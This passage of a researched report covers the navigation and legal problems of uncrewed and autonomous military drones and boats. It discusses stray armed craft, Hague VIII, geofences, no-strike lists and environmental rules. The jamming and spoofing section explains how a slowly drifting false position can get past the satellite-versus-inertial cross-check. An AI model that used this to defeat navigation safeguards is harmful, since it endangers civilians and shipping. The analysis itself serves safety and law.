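Civil drones are more encouraging. The FAA normally requires operators to keep a drone in sight, but by December 2025 it had granted more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight. GAO found that most of the waivers relied on ADS-B receivers. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that participants in the first phase of the FAA's BEYOND trials made more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the operator's sight. Without a count of close encounters, these figures do not measure how well the avoidance equipment works.

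Reliable Robotics has completed flight tests of a detect-and-avoid system for large uncrewed aircraft around airports, under an FAA contract, according to *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* (Sampson, 2026). Together with the FAA's equipment orders of February 2026, such tests give manufacturers a published numerical standard to build and test against, which makers of autonomous boats still lack.

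General rules for flight beyond the operator's sight are taking longer. The FAA proposed them in August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review, four days before it was due. The most contested part is right of way. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone that broadcasts its position would have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not. The FAA reopened this question for public comment in January 2026, in a further notice on *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

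Supporters can argue that a drone cannot reliably yield to an aircraft it cannot detect, and that the FAA plans to allow a cheap portable transmitter that would let any pilot keep priority. The US Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association objected to yielding as early as 2022. It told the FAA that its pilots can't give way to drones because drones are hard to see and can be much faster and more agile. This is a strong objection, because a right-of-way rule only prevents collisions if the party that must yield can see the other and get out of the way.

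Military drones can use much of this work. A large armed drone flying between bases in peacetime can carry the same receiver, radar and software as a civil cargo drone, broadcast its position and communicate with air traffic controllers. There is little excuse for a lower standard on such flights, and due regard could reasonably mean meeting the civil standard.

Much less of this civil technology carries over to a small munition on its way to a target in wartime. Civil systems depend on most other aircraft broadcasting honestly, radio links failing only briefly and no one trying to cause a collision. They also depend on the drone being able to turn back or land when the situation is unclear, whereas a one-way weapon carries a warhead and may have nowhere to land. The FAA's equipment orders do not require armed forces to fit any of this equipment to their weapons. Commanders who send such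 weapons through shared airspace still have to rely mainly on keeping civil aircraft out of the area, which requires advance warning.

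## Lost position, lost link and stray weapons

Advance warning protects other traffic only if the weapon stays inside the area that the warning covers. Its software needs the correct position to keep it there, and its operators need a working radio link to call it back. Around the Black Sea and the Baltic, armed craft that had apparently lost their position, their link or both have run ashore on public beaches or flown into countries that were not at war.

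### How a craft finds its position

Most uncrewed craft navigate by satellite. The receiver picks up timed radio signals from at least four satellites and calculates its distance from each by how long the signal took to arrive. Three distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Its clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second would shift every distance by 300 metres, so it uses the fourth signal to correct the time. The position is usually right to within a few metres, however long the journey lasts. But the signals are extremely faint after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them.

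Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and the software adds these up to estimate how far the craft has moved from its starting point. Small errors add up too. If an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, b, the position error after time t is roughly:

Position error ≈ ½ × b × t²

A bias of one thousandth of gravity is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. After one minute, the position is off by ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After ten minutes the error is 1.8 kilometres, because ten times the time gives a hundred times the error. An error of 0.06 degrees in the software's estimate of which way is down has the same effect, because the software then counts a little of the Earth's gravity as forward motion. After the first ten minutes or so, the position error from these sources grows more slowly than the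 formula predicts, but gyroscope errors accumulate alongside it.

A craft with poor inertial sensors may fall back on estimating its position from a compass and its speed through the air or water. This method ignores wind and current, so a steady crosswind of 10 metres a second pushes a drone 36 kilometres off course in an hour.

Image matching can remove the accumulated error. The software compares the view from a downward-looking camera with stored satellite pictures, or measured ground heights with a terrain map, and a good match gives a fresh position. The method is useless over open sea, where one patch of water looks like another. Snow hides roads and field edges, and shelling can change a town so much that the stored picture no longer matches. Waiting longer between matches also makes the next one harder. After one minute of the drift described above, the software has to search a circle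 18 metres in radius. After ten minutes, the circle is 10,000 times larger in area and much more likely to contain a street that resembles the right one.

Designers therefore combine methods. *Ukraine's "Suicide Drone Boats" and International Law* (Lieber Institute, US Military Academy, 2023) describes the boats that attacked Russian ships at Sevastopol in October 2022. Their specifications indicated satellite and inertial navigation. A remote pilot apparently took over by video for the final run, so only the navigation seems to have been autonomous.

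### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means transmitting noise on the satellites' frequencies. The receiver can no longer pick out the signals, so it reports that it has no position. This loss is serious but easy to detect, so the software can switch to inertial navigation, warn the operator and estimate how quickly its position error is growing.

Spoofing means transmitting imitation satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. The receiver may raise no alarm because no signal is missing. The autopilot then steers the drone off course while trying to keep it on course. If the false position is 2 kilometres east of the real one, the autopilot corrects by flying 2 kilometres west, and the operator's map shows the drone exactly on its route.

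The usual defence against spoofing is to compare the satellite position with the inertial one. A sudden jump of 2 kilometres reveals the spoofing, because no drone can move that fast. A spoofer can avoid detection by starting near the true position and moving the false one away slowly. If the difference grows no faster than ordinary inertial drift, this check gives no good grounds for rejecting the false position. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct their inertial estimates, so a false signal that passes the check can corrupt those too. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate than civil ones, whose format is public, but an enemy can still jam them.

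### What a craft does when the link drops

Lost link is the loss of the radio connection between an uncrewed craft and its operator. Enemy jamming can cause it, and so can a hill, a wave, a broken antenna or a satellite outage. Nobody can send the craft new instructions once the link is lost, so designers have to choose its response in advance.

| Response | Where it works | How it can endanger civilians |
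|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | Short interruptions in empty water or airspace | The craft blocks a shipping lane or air route, then drifts or falls when its fuel runs out |
| Return to base | The position is still reliable | It crosses traffic on a route that nobody has cleared, and may bring a live warhead into a harbour |
| Continue the mission | The target is fixed and the order recent | Nobody can call off the attack if a ferry has moored beside the target |
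| Land or run ashore | An empty stretch of ground or coast is near | People may be there, or may find the craft and handle it |
| Disarm | The fuze and its power supply still work | The hull remains a collision hazard, and finders cannot see whether the charge is safe |
| Scuttle or self-destruct | Deep water with nobody close by | The blast can hit a nearby boat, and trawlers can net explosives from the seabed |

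Several of these responses depend on a correct position. A spoofed craft that tries to return to base may arrive somewhere else, and the same error makes any boundary programmed around a hospital or a harbour ineffective. A craft programmed for caution might hold for a few minutes, return only if its satellite and inertial positions agree, and otherwise disarm and stop its engine away from traffic. The military drawback is that an enemy could then turn back attacking craft just by jamming them.

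### Armed boats on civilian shores

On 20 March 2026 an armed American-made sea drone, the AEGIR-W, ran aground on a beach in the Ünye district of northern Turkey, and local people reported it. *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026) reports that navy specialists inspected it the next day and found it still operational and carrying a warhead. They towed it out to sea and blew it up. The drone is just under 10 metres long, can exceed 25 knots and can carry up to 300 kilograms for 500 nautical miles. It was the fifth uncontrolled sea drone to reach Turkey since September 2025. The earlier ones belonged to Ukraine's Magura family.

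An AEGIR-W can run autonomously or under an operator's control, and nobody has said which mode this one was in. The Aviationist (2026) says Ukraine was most likely using the boat and lost control of it. It considers Russian action unlikely because Russia's defence ministry had not mentioned the boat in its daily updates. This is weak evidence, since a jamming unit may not know which craft it has affected. The boat would look much the same on the beach whether it had a software fault, an engine failure or a lost link.

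In May 2026 Greek fishermen found a five-metre Magura V3 naval drone in a sea cave on the island of Lefkada. They said its engine was running and it was moving in circles (The Maritime Executive, *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea*, 2026). The boat might have been following a hold-position command after losing its link, or its rudder might have jammed. Officials told Marine Link that it had three detonators (*Fishermen Find Ukrainian-Made Naval Drone in Greek Island Cave*, 2026). To Vima's *Ukrainian drone with 220 lbs of explosives found in Greece* reports that it carried about 100 kilograms of explosives and had no onboard recorder, which makes the cause harder to establish. How the boat got there is unclear. DW notes that Ukraine has admitted using drones against Russian oil tankers in the Mediterranean.

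Romania dealt with an even larger charge in April 2024. A capsized drone boat, built on an American rescue-boat hull, was floating in its waters with a Soviet-era warhead of about 500 kilograms, according to MCAC's *Sea Drone Found In Black Sea Is American Boat*, a page from a security centre of the US state of Maryland. In August 2026 Romanian divers destroyed two Russian-made drones near an offshore gas project after a ship working there spotted them. Ars Technica's report, *Russian drones found near vital European offshore gas site, get blown up* (2026), does not give their type.

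Many of the "drones" found on beaches, however, are aircraft that crashed into the sea rather than stray boats, and some carry no explosives. Fakti.bg (2026) reports that the one Bulgarian forces recovered near Tsarevo in August 2026 was an electric reconnaissance aircraft 1.8 metres long. Bulgarian National Radio's *Harmanite Beach in Sozopol was closed* describes another with seashells on its body, which suggested that it had spent months in the water. By contrast, Daily Sabah's *Suspected explosive-laden drone found, destroyed on Istanbul coast* describes the wreck of an attack aircraft with its explosive charge still attached. Counting all of these as runaway boats would exaggerate how often boats escape control, but swimmers cannot tell which wrecks are dangerous.

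### Attack drones over NATO countries

Stray aircraft have crossed borders much more often than stray boats. By summer 2026, Ukrainian drones were entering neighbouring NATO states almost weekly, according to Mint's *NATO Jet Downs Drone as Concerns Grow Over Russia Threat*. In March, two crashed in south-eastern Finland and one struck a power station in eastern Estonia, close to the Russian port that Ukraine was attacking. In May, several drones flew into Latvia from Russia and one crashed near an oil storage site, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. The Latvian prime minister announced her resignation days later, after a dispute over the response.

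Even a drone that hits nothing can disrupt civilian life. On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot one down over Estonia with a missile, about 15 minutes after it entered the country. That day an alert in Latvia stopped trains, school examinations and shopping near the Russian border, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). When an Italian jet shot down another drone over Latvia on 14 August, Finland restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland as a precaution, according to LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*.

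Electronic interference is a credible explanation for many of these flights. The Estonian military reported jamming and spoofing when the May drone came in. According to Mint, Russian interference leaves drones to drift with the wind or fly default paths, as one would expect of a drone that has lost its satellite position and is steering by compass.

Whether Russia deliberately steers the drones into NATO countries is much less certain. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it does. Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. The Kyiv Independent reports that officials have found no sign that Ukraine aimed at its allies, and that each incident happened during Ukrainian strikes on Russia.

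Investigators who recover a drone's memory could compare its recorded positions with its radar track. If the recorded positions stop, someone probably jammed the receiver, but if they drift smoothly away from the radar track, spoofing is more likely. Even then, the spoofer may only have wanted to push the drone away from a port, without caring where it went.

Some incursions look deliberate. Polish authorities counted 19 breaches of the country's airspace on the night in September 2025 when drones forced it to close airports. One navigation fault might explain a single stray but probably not 19, although interference over a wide area could affect a whole group. Mint reports that Russia has been testing NATO's defences with drones and missiles that could be mistaken for strays. American intelligence concluded that Russia had probably sent the explosive drone found near a Ukrainian cargo plane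 at a German airport in August 2026.

| Case | Most likely cause | What is known about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIR-W, Turkey, March 2026 | Loss of control, for an unknown reason | Capable of autonomous operation, but the mode in use is not public |
| Magura V3, Greece, May 2026 | Unknown | Not reported |
| Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states, 2026 | Russian jamming or spoofing | Probably flying programmed routes to targets that people had chosen |
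| Russian drones in Poland, September 2025 | Probably deliberate, at least in part | Not reported |
| Explosive drone at a German airport, August 2026 | Deliberate, according to American intelligence | Not reported |

These cases are relevant to autonomous weapons, which use the same receivers, inertial sensors and radios, although none of them shows a weapon selecting the wrong target by itself. A lost autonomous weapon could do more damage than a lost drone on a programmed route, which crashes or explodes at the wrong coordinates. The autonomous weapon might search for targets wherever it ended up, so a lost boat could come across a harbour full of ships and attack them.

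Some cases may never be explained. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that a drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia on 27 November 2026. The Latvian military's interceptor drone returned, but its flight had not established where the first drone was from or whether anyone had destroyed it.

### The 1907 rule on drifting mines and spent torpedoes

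States faced a similar problem after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which both sides laid large numbers of mines. Their answer was the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), known as Hague VIII. Article 1 sets three rules:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
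- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The convention also requires states to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping around anchored mines, warn shipowners once military needs allow, and try to remove the mines after the war. Article 7 weakens the convention by applying it only if every state fighting in a war has joined it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and covers only automatic contact mines. He also finds that it has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. Any duty on today's drone boats would most likely come from customary law.

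Several lawyers think the principle should extend to these boats. The Lieber Institute's article points out that a one-way attack boat, like a torpedo, travels through water, is designed to strike ships and threatens civilian traffic if it misses. The article considers extending the principle the stronger position because doing so serves the rule's purpose of protecting shipping. The opposing argument is that the treaty never defines a torpedo and dealt with the crude weapons of its day, which nobody could steer after launch, whereas a pilot can turn a drone boat around or bring it home.

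That objection is convincing only while the link works. Once an operator has lost a boat, being able to steer it no longer protects anyone, and the AEGIR-W on the Turkish beach was as dangerous to bystanders as a loose mine. Writing on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Zeith (2026) also rejects the view that the rules protecting civilians are looser at sea than on land, in *Waging warfare at sea*. In early 2026 experts were updating the San Remo Manual, an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare, and the update gives states an opportunity to settle the point.

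Reusable boats are harder to classify. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, suggest that a craft meant for a single attack resembles a torpedo, while one that its owner can recover does not. They add that a reading based on the treaty's purpose could cover both, because a lost reusable craft is also a hazard. An attack boat classed with torpedoes can also be a vessel under the collision regulations, as concluded earlier, because those regulations govern how it moves through traffic, while the treaty covering torpedoes governs what happens to its explosive when an attack fails.

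The rule is also hard to apply to autonomous boats, because it is unclear when such a boat has "missed" or when anyone has ceased to control it. A torpedo makes one run, but a boat that fails to hit a ship may turn round and try again, or wait for another, as Nasu and Letts note. *From technology to law* proposes that boats under human control or supervision should neutralise themselves within an hour after the operator loses control of them, fully autonomous boats within an hour after losing contact with headquarters, and one-way attack boats after missing. The article presents this as a rule that states should adopt, not as existing law.

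Navies would probably resist a one-hour limit on lost contact. A boat travelling at 25 knots needs eight hours to cover 200 nautical miles, and its commander may want it to stay silent the whole way. An enemy could also disarm an entire attack by jamming it for an hour. But an hour may be too long to keep civilians safe. A mine in a one-knot current drifts less than 2 kilometres in that time, while a runaway boat at 25 knots travels 46 kilometres.

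A better trigger might be limits that the commander sets before launch, such as an area, a latest time and a maximum position error. The boat would disarm and stop its engine once it passed any of them, whether or not it still had a link. This would allow a long silent approach but still disarm a boat that had drifted towards a neutral coast. The American directive has similar time and area limits. Spoofing might prevent the boat from detecting that it had left the area, but the time limit would eventually disarm it.

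### How reliably weapons disarm themselves

The delegates of 1907 knew that many navies did not yet have mines that could make themselves safe. Article 6 let those navies keep their existing mines as long as they undertook to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Modern fuzes can run a timer, respond to a coded command or require continuous power to stay armed. But there are no published figures on how often such devices work on drone boats, and armed forces have little reason to release any.

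The beach finds show that some boats arrive with their explosives on board, but not that a disarming device failed, because the boat may never have had one. A fuze can also be safe while the explosive is still there, and press reports rarely say whether the fuze was live. The finds cannot be used to calculate a failure rate either. If a device sinks 95 out of 100 lost boats, only the other five can reach a beach, and someone who counted only beached boats would conclude that the device never works.

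Experience on land gives some reason for doubt. In 2006 Israel fired M85 bomblets, small explosives released from a shell, into southern Lebanon. Many had a backup fuze meant to destroy them if they failed to explode on impact. Earlier tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would remain dangerous, but clearance specialists later estimated 5 to 10 per cent or more from what they found on the ground. These percentages don't apply to a boat in salt water, but a similar gap between test and battlefield results could well appear, since a lost boat may have been shot at, flooded or left without power for weeks.

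The damage that causes a boat to stray can also stop it from disarming. If one battery powers the radio, the steering and the fuze's timer, a single flooded compartment can disable all three. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the disarming device its own battery and clock, or by designing the fuze to become safe when the power fails. Enemy gunfire may still destroy the boat's controls and the disarming device at once.

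Bomb-disposal teams cannot rely on any of this when they approach an unfamiliar hull. In July 2026 a Turkish minehunter inspected a broken aerial drone floating off Bulgaria, and its underwater check found no munition attached. The joint Bulgarian, Romanian and Turkish mine-clearing group destroyed the drone anyway because it might have contained explosives, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Drone carried by waves has been neutralized* (2026).

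## Keep-out areas and protected habitats

A craft that has lost its position may stray into a forbidden area without detecting it. Even a craft with a perfect position fix will do the same if its map omits or misplaces the area, or if someone has switched the boundary off.

### Boundaries for movement and for attack

A geofence limits where a craft may go. Engineers draw it as a closed line through a series of coordinates. Several times a second, the software checks whether the craft's calculated position is on the wrong side of the line. Better designs also check whether the craft can still stop or turn before reaching it. If the craft fails either check, the software changes its course, stops it or alerts an operator.

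A no-strike list gives the locations of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites that forces may not target. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) sets out American policy on such lists. Under a later version (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), staff first identify and nominate a site, then add it to the list, verify and approve the entry, distribute the list, and change the site's status when necessary. Planners can then compare each intended target with the list before launch. An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, so it would have to carry the list and make the comparison itself.

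An autonomous weapon needs both geofences and no-strike entries. A geofence around a town keeps an armed boat out but does not stop it from firing into the town from outside. A no-strike entry for a lighthouse stops the boat from attacking it but not from running into it. Because blast and fragments spread, the entry also has to cover more ground than the building itself.

### Errors between survey and craft

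Someone surveys the sites and enters them in a database, planners copy the relevant part into a mission file, and a technician loads the file onto the craft. Each step can add an error that the next person can't easily notice.

A protected site can be missing from a database from the start because nobody surveyed the area. The Marine Mammal Commission (2025), an independent American agency, reviewed the figures that the US Navy used to estimate harm to animals from its training off California and Hawaii. The Navy had entered a density of zero for California sea lions in the part of San Diego Bay south of the Coronado Bridge. The survey behind that figure had not covered the area, and another Navy report listed 237 sightings there. The commission wrote, "Lack of observation effort does not equate to lack of species occurrence." A database of clinics would have the same fault if it did not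 distinguish villages without a clinic from villages that nobody had checked.

Old data can stay in use for years. The Marine Mammal Commission also found that the Navy had used an unpublished estimate of 48,780 Guadalupe fur seals, although a peer-reviewed figure of 72,631 had been available for two and a half years. The Navy does not plan to replace its density figures until 2031.

Stale data has led to deaths in war. In May 1999, American planners looking for a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade mistakenly targeted the Chinese embassy, and the bombing killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier.

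A correct no-strike list does not protect a site if the aircraft leaves without it. In October 2015 a crewed American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the American military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. The coordinates of the intended target then led the aircraft's sensors to an open field, so the crew chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. Headquarters had the list and received the crew's coordinates shortly before the attack, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's. Although the gunship was crewed, the case is relevant because an autonomous weapon would depend on the same databases and similar preparation.

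People can also make mistakes when copying coordinates. If a clerk enters 34 degrees 30 minutes north as 34.30 degrees, the recorded position is 22 kilometres too far south, because 30 minutes is half a degree.

Finally, people switch boundaries off, sometimes for good reasons. A boat may have to enter a reserve to rescue someone, or its target may lie just inside the line. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. The danger for a military craft is that the boundary stays off for the next mission. The operator may also assume it is on, whereas the Baltimore test crew knew they had disabled their boat's collision avoidance. A sensible design would restore the boundary after each mission and show its status on the operator's screen.

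### How wide the margin has to be

Even a correct boundary has to lie some distance outside the place it protects. Suppose a boat heads straight for a reef at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second. Its calculated position may be wrong by 500 metres, the error that the inertial sensor described earlier accumulates in about five minutes without a satellite signal. The software and steering gear take 20 seconds to respond, during which the boat travels 309 metres. It needs another 100 metres to complete the turn, and the reef may lie 50 metres from where the chart shows it.

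Margin = 500 + 309 + 100 + 50 = 959 metres, or about 960

The position and map errors will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction. If they are independent, an engineer can combine them as √(500² + 50²), which gives 502 metres instead of 550. That saves less than 50 metres and doesn't reduce the other 409, which the boat needs every time. Better navigation and lower speed save much more.

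| Conditions | Position error | Travel in 20 seconds | Turn | Map error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 knots, poor position | 500 m | 309 m | 100 m | 50 m | 959 m |
| 30 knots, good satellite position | 10 m | 309 m | 100 m | 50 m | 469 m |
| 10 knots, poor position | 500 m | 103 m | 100 m | 50 m | 753 m |
| 10 knots, good satellite position | 10 m | 103 m | 100 m | 50 m | 263 m |

In a strait 2 kilometres wide with protected shores on both sides, two margins of 960 metres leave a lane of 80 metres. Rule 9 of the collision regulations requires vessels in a narrow channel to keep to its starboard side, so a boat held in the middle by its geofence would be close to oncoming traffic. The Bosporus is about 700 metres across at its narrowest, and margins of 960 metres would leave no permitted water there. The boat would have a lane only if it had a good position fix and slowed to 10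 knots, which would shrink the margins enough to leave about 170 metres.

A margin can also make the closed area around a small reef much larger than the reef itself. A round reef 400 metres across covers 0.13 square kilometres. With a 960-metre margin, the closed area is 4.2 square kilometres, or 34 times the size of the reef. If several such reefs are near each other, their closed areas can cover a whole coast, which gives a commander a strong reason to shrink the margins.

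A better solution is a margin that widens as the software's estimate of its position error grows. This works against jamming but not against good spoofing, which keeps the estimated error small while the actual error grows.

### Habitats that move

A hospital doesn't move, so one good survey may protect it for years. But a sandbank that is empty in February may hold thousands of nests in May. Fishing crews move their nets and pots from week to week, and a whale swimming steadily at 3 knots can be 130 kilometres from where someone saw it the day before.

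Seasonal restrictions can protect animals whose movements are predictable. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2025), the American agency that issues the Navy's permits to disturb or harm marine mammals, published a rule for Atlantic training and testing that November. It bans explosive sonobuoys, floating devices that use a charge to make sound, within 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) of a right whale area off the south-eastern United States from 15 November to 15 April. The ban lasts all year around an area for the rare Rice's whale. A program can easily apply such dates. The buffer is nearly six times the navigation margin calculated above because sound from an explosion carries a long way under water. A drone boat can carry a much larger charge, so it might need a wider buffer.

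Right whales move unpredictably, so protecting them requires up-to-date reports. American authorities announce temporary slow zones, normally for 15 days, when observers see or hear the whales. A boat that keeps radio silence on its way to a target may never receive the announcement.

### Lookouts, cameras and hydrophones

An uncrewed boat lacks the last protection a crewed ship offers whales, a sailor on deck who can see them. According to the Marine Mammal Commission, the Navy's plans for Hawaii and California include visual monitoring, followed by a delay or shutdown when an animal comes too close.

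American permits have dealt awkwardly with autonomous vessels. The 2018 rules for Hawaii and Southern California required Navy vessels to keep their distance from whales, but exempted vessels that were submerged or operating autonomously. The successor rule, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Takes of Marine Mammals Incidental to Specified Activities* (2025), requires measures against vessel strikes and limits activity in biologically important areas and seasons. It also requires reports of animals struck by "any vessel engaged in military readiness activities", a phrase broad enough to include a drone boat. A report still depends on someone noticing the impact. A small boat's motion sensors would probably record a jolt, but the record would be useful only if the operators kept the data.

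Speed limits do little to protect right whales from small autonomous boats. The 2008 US rule limiting ships to 10 knots in right whale areas covered only vessels at least 65 feet long and exempted federal ones. The Corsair and the GARC are both far shorter.

Human lookouts set an imperfect standard. A 2022 study of US Navy lookouts by Oedekoven and Thomas found that they miss many animals, and the commission cited it when asking for more use of hydrophones, or underwater microphones. Two US Navy vessels struck large whales off Southern California in June and July 2021, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (2023). The agency describes them only as Navy vessels, so the strikes are not evidence about uncrewed craft. It also reports that monitoring since 2006 has found no harm to whole populations on heavily used Navy ranges, but that monitoring covers past training, in which drone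 boats played little part.

Thermal cameras can spot whales better than people can in good conditions. Daniel Zitterbart and colleagues reported in 2013 that an automatic system on a polar research ship detected whale blows almost equally well in every direction out to 5 kilometres, by day and night, and found more of them than human observers did. A small boat in a warm sea would lack the ship's two advantages, a camera mounted high above the waves and cold air and water that make a warm blow stand out.

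Cameras cannot detect a whale under water. A boat travelling at 30 knots crosses the camera's 5-kilometre range in less than five and a half minutes, so a whale that dives for ten minutes can go down before the boat comes within range and surface in front of the bow.

Hydrophones can detect submerged whales, but only those that make sounds, and right whale mothers with young calves are often quiet. A single ordinary hydrophone also gives little idea of where the whale is, and the noise of a fast boat can drown out its call. The commission wanted the Navy to listen for whales before ship shock trials, which test a new ship by setting off charges near it. The National Marine Fisheries Service refused, citing the expense and the limited success of listening during a trial in 2001. It also refused to require hydrophones before bombing and missile exercises, because the aircraft involved cannot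 drop them and extra equipment would strain staff and logistics. A slower craft could listen ahead of an attack boat and radio its findings back, though the transmissions might reveal the route.

### What the law of war protects

Those permits cover training and testing. The best-known environmental rules for war are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on protecting war victims. Article 35(3) bans methods and means of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. Article 55 requires care to prevent such damage, repeats the ban where the damage would threaten people's health or survival, and forbids attacking the environment in reprisal.

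The threshold is very high because the damage must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once. The protocol does not define these terms, but its negotiators generally thought of "long-term" as decades. In the Red Cross guidelines on the natural environment, revised in 2020, "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres. The damage from one drone boat wrecking a reef would almost never qualify. Article 55 also applies to naval warfare only where the fighting may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol.

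The ordinary rules on attacks are more useful. Under the Red Cross guidelines, every part of the natural environment is civilian unless it becomes a military objective. A commander must therefore take precautions to limit damage to a reef, and may not attack if the expected damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The reef does not have to cover hundreds of square kilometres to be protected. But these rules govern attacks, so they do not cover a boat that runs onto a reef on its way to a target.

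The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 27 principles on the environment and armed conflict in 2022. The principles encourage states to designate environmentally important areas as protected zones. A zone that states establish by agreement is immune from attack unless it contains a military objective. The San Remo Manual encourages enemies to agree not to fight in waters with rare or fragile ecosystems. Neither text is binding in itself, though both restate some binding law. Agreed zones would suit autonomous weapons because programmers could load the zones' coordinates directly. But it is hard to get enemies to agree on zones, and a zone can lose its immunity if even one warship anchors there.

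### Fires and a deserted colony

There is little direct evidence of environmental damage. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a test of the Anvil, an interceptor drone made by Anduril, had led to a fire in Oregon that August, which burned 22 acres (about 9 hectares). The Red Cross threshold for widespread damage is thousands of times larger.

The U.S. Marine Corps describes the Anvil as a four-rotor drone that operators control through Anduril's Lattice software. According to Polygon Journal's *U.S. Steps Closer to Fielding Autonomous Drone Interceptor*, it weighs about 11.6 pounds and navigates by itself, but a person authorises the strike. If that was also true in the Oregon test, the Anvil was not acting as an autonomous weapon. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, lists the fire among failures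 of AI-driven weapons. It attributes the fire to a drone crash but does not explain why the drone crashed. A mechanical fault could have caused the crash, so the fire is not evidence of a software failure.

Two other fires in Oregon followed drone crashes. A reconnaissance drone weighing 150 to 200 pounds crashed soon after take-off at Pendleton in 2018 and set wheat stubble alight, according to KLCC's *Defense Contractor Stops Drone Testing After Crash, Fire In Pendleton* (2018). OECD's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crash Causes Oregon Field Fire* (2022) describes a test in which a delivery drone's motor failed and its lithium battery then started a fire that burned several acres of farmland. A geofence can keep a drone on its range, but it won't stop a fire from spreading beyond the range. Testers can reduce that risk by flying when the ground is wet and keeping a fire crew nearby.

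The clearest case of damage to a reserve involved a small civilian drone that carried no explosives. In May 2021 it crashed on a nesting island in the Bolsa Chica Ecological Reserve in California, where drones were illegal. About 3,000 elegant terns fled and abandoned at least 1,500 eggs. The same crash a few months later, after the nesting season, would have disturbed far fewer birds.

Collisions with wildlife are harder to count at sea. A dead whale often sinks, and an attack boat that hits one may be destroyed minutes later, along with its records.

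## Telling civilians and civilian objects from targets

A keep-out boundary protects only places that someone has mapped. People walking past a target and the cars and boats around it are not on any map, so an autonomous weapon has to recognise them from its own sensor readings.

### What distinction, proportionality and precaution require

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

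The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, but people and objects can move in and out of these categories. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

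The proportionality rule bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town may justify a risk to passers-by that destroying an empty army lorry would not.

The principle of precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil if nobody can recall the weapon.

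Sensors measure shape, heat, motion and radio emissions. The table compares these measurements with the facts on which the law depends.

| What the law depends on | What a sensor can measure | How the measurement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is a combatant | Outline, body heat, clothing, an object in the hands | A farmer may carry a rifle against thieves, and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes |
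| Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting | Position and movement | A man digging beside a road may be laying a mine or clearing a drain |
| Whether a fighter is surrendering | Raised arms, a white cloth | Smoke or a steep camera angle can hide the gesture |
| Whether a fighter is too badly wounded to fight | A body lying still | A sniper also lies still |
| The current use of a vehicle | Shape, engine heat, speed | A bus looks the same with soldiers or schoolchildren inside |
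| Whether the harm would be excessive | The number of people in view | People indoors don't appear, and no sensor measures military advantage |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a similar example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a bus carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian service before the strike. A classifier that has learned what the bus looks like will still get its status wrong.

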